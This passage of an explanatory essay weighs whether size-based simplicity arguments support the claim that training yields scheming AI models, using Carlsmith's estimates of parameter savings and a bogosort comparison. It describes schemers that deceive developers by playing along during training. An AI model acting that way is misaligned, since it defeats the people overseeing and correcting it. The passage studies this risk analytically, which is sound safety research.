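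The two conclusions can differ because they rely on different measures of size. The minimal-circuit argument is based on the number of operations, while the argument for scheming is based on the number of parameters or the length of a description. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives the example of bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Bogosort has about the shortest description a sorting method can have, but it takes a huge number of operations. A compact planner that works out good behavior from a simple goal could likewise have a short description but need many operations to run. If training minimized one of these measures, it would generally not minimize the other.

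The gap weakens this argument at least as much. Suppose the simplest schemer has size S and the simplest aligned model has size (1 + δ)·S. If training can end up anywhere within a factor g of the minimum size, and δ is smaller than g − 1, then training could produce either model, and size doesn't determine which.

Carlsmith offers rough estimates of how small δ might be. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes about a million parameters on average, so leaving one out would save at most about a millionth of the network. This overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand what its developers want in order to play along. It can save only on the parameters that point its motivation at one concept rather than another. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, an efficient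 pointer needs about 50 bits, which at one bit per parameter is a twenty-billionth of the network. For savings this small to determine whether training produces a schemer, training would have to come within a millionth of the minimum size, or much closer. Networks that can lose half their weights with almost no loss in performance are much further from the minimum than that.

Strict minimization would also lead training to the simplest goal that motivates scheming, which might, oddly, have nothing to do with the training task. In Carlsmith's example, a model learns to collect gold coins but ends up wanting to maximize hydrogen because that is the simplest goal. He doubts this would happen, and most accounts of scheming instead assume goals with some connection to training.

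A weaker claim, that training favors simpler goals without finding the simplest, is compatible with the gap, as is the claim about pressure at the margin. It has the same problem, since a saving of a millionth of the parameters is far smaller than the 5% in the Chinchilla example and would matter even less in a network with parameters to spare. Size alone therefore gives little support to either side. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates the path to deceptive alignment as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases (its tendencies to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well) and on how people use the model.

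The gap doesn't affect other arguments for scheming. The one Carlsmith takes most seriously doesn't require training to minimize anything. It is that there are many ways for a model to be a schemer and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves some weight until there is evidence against it.
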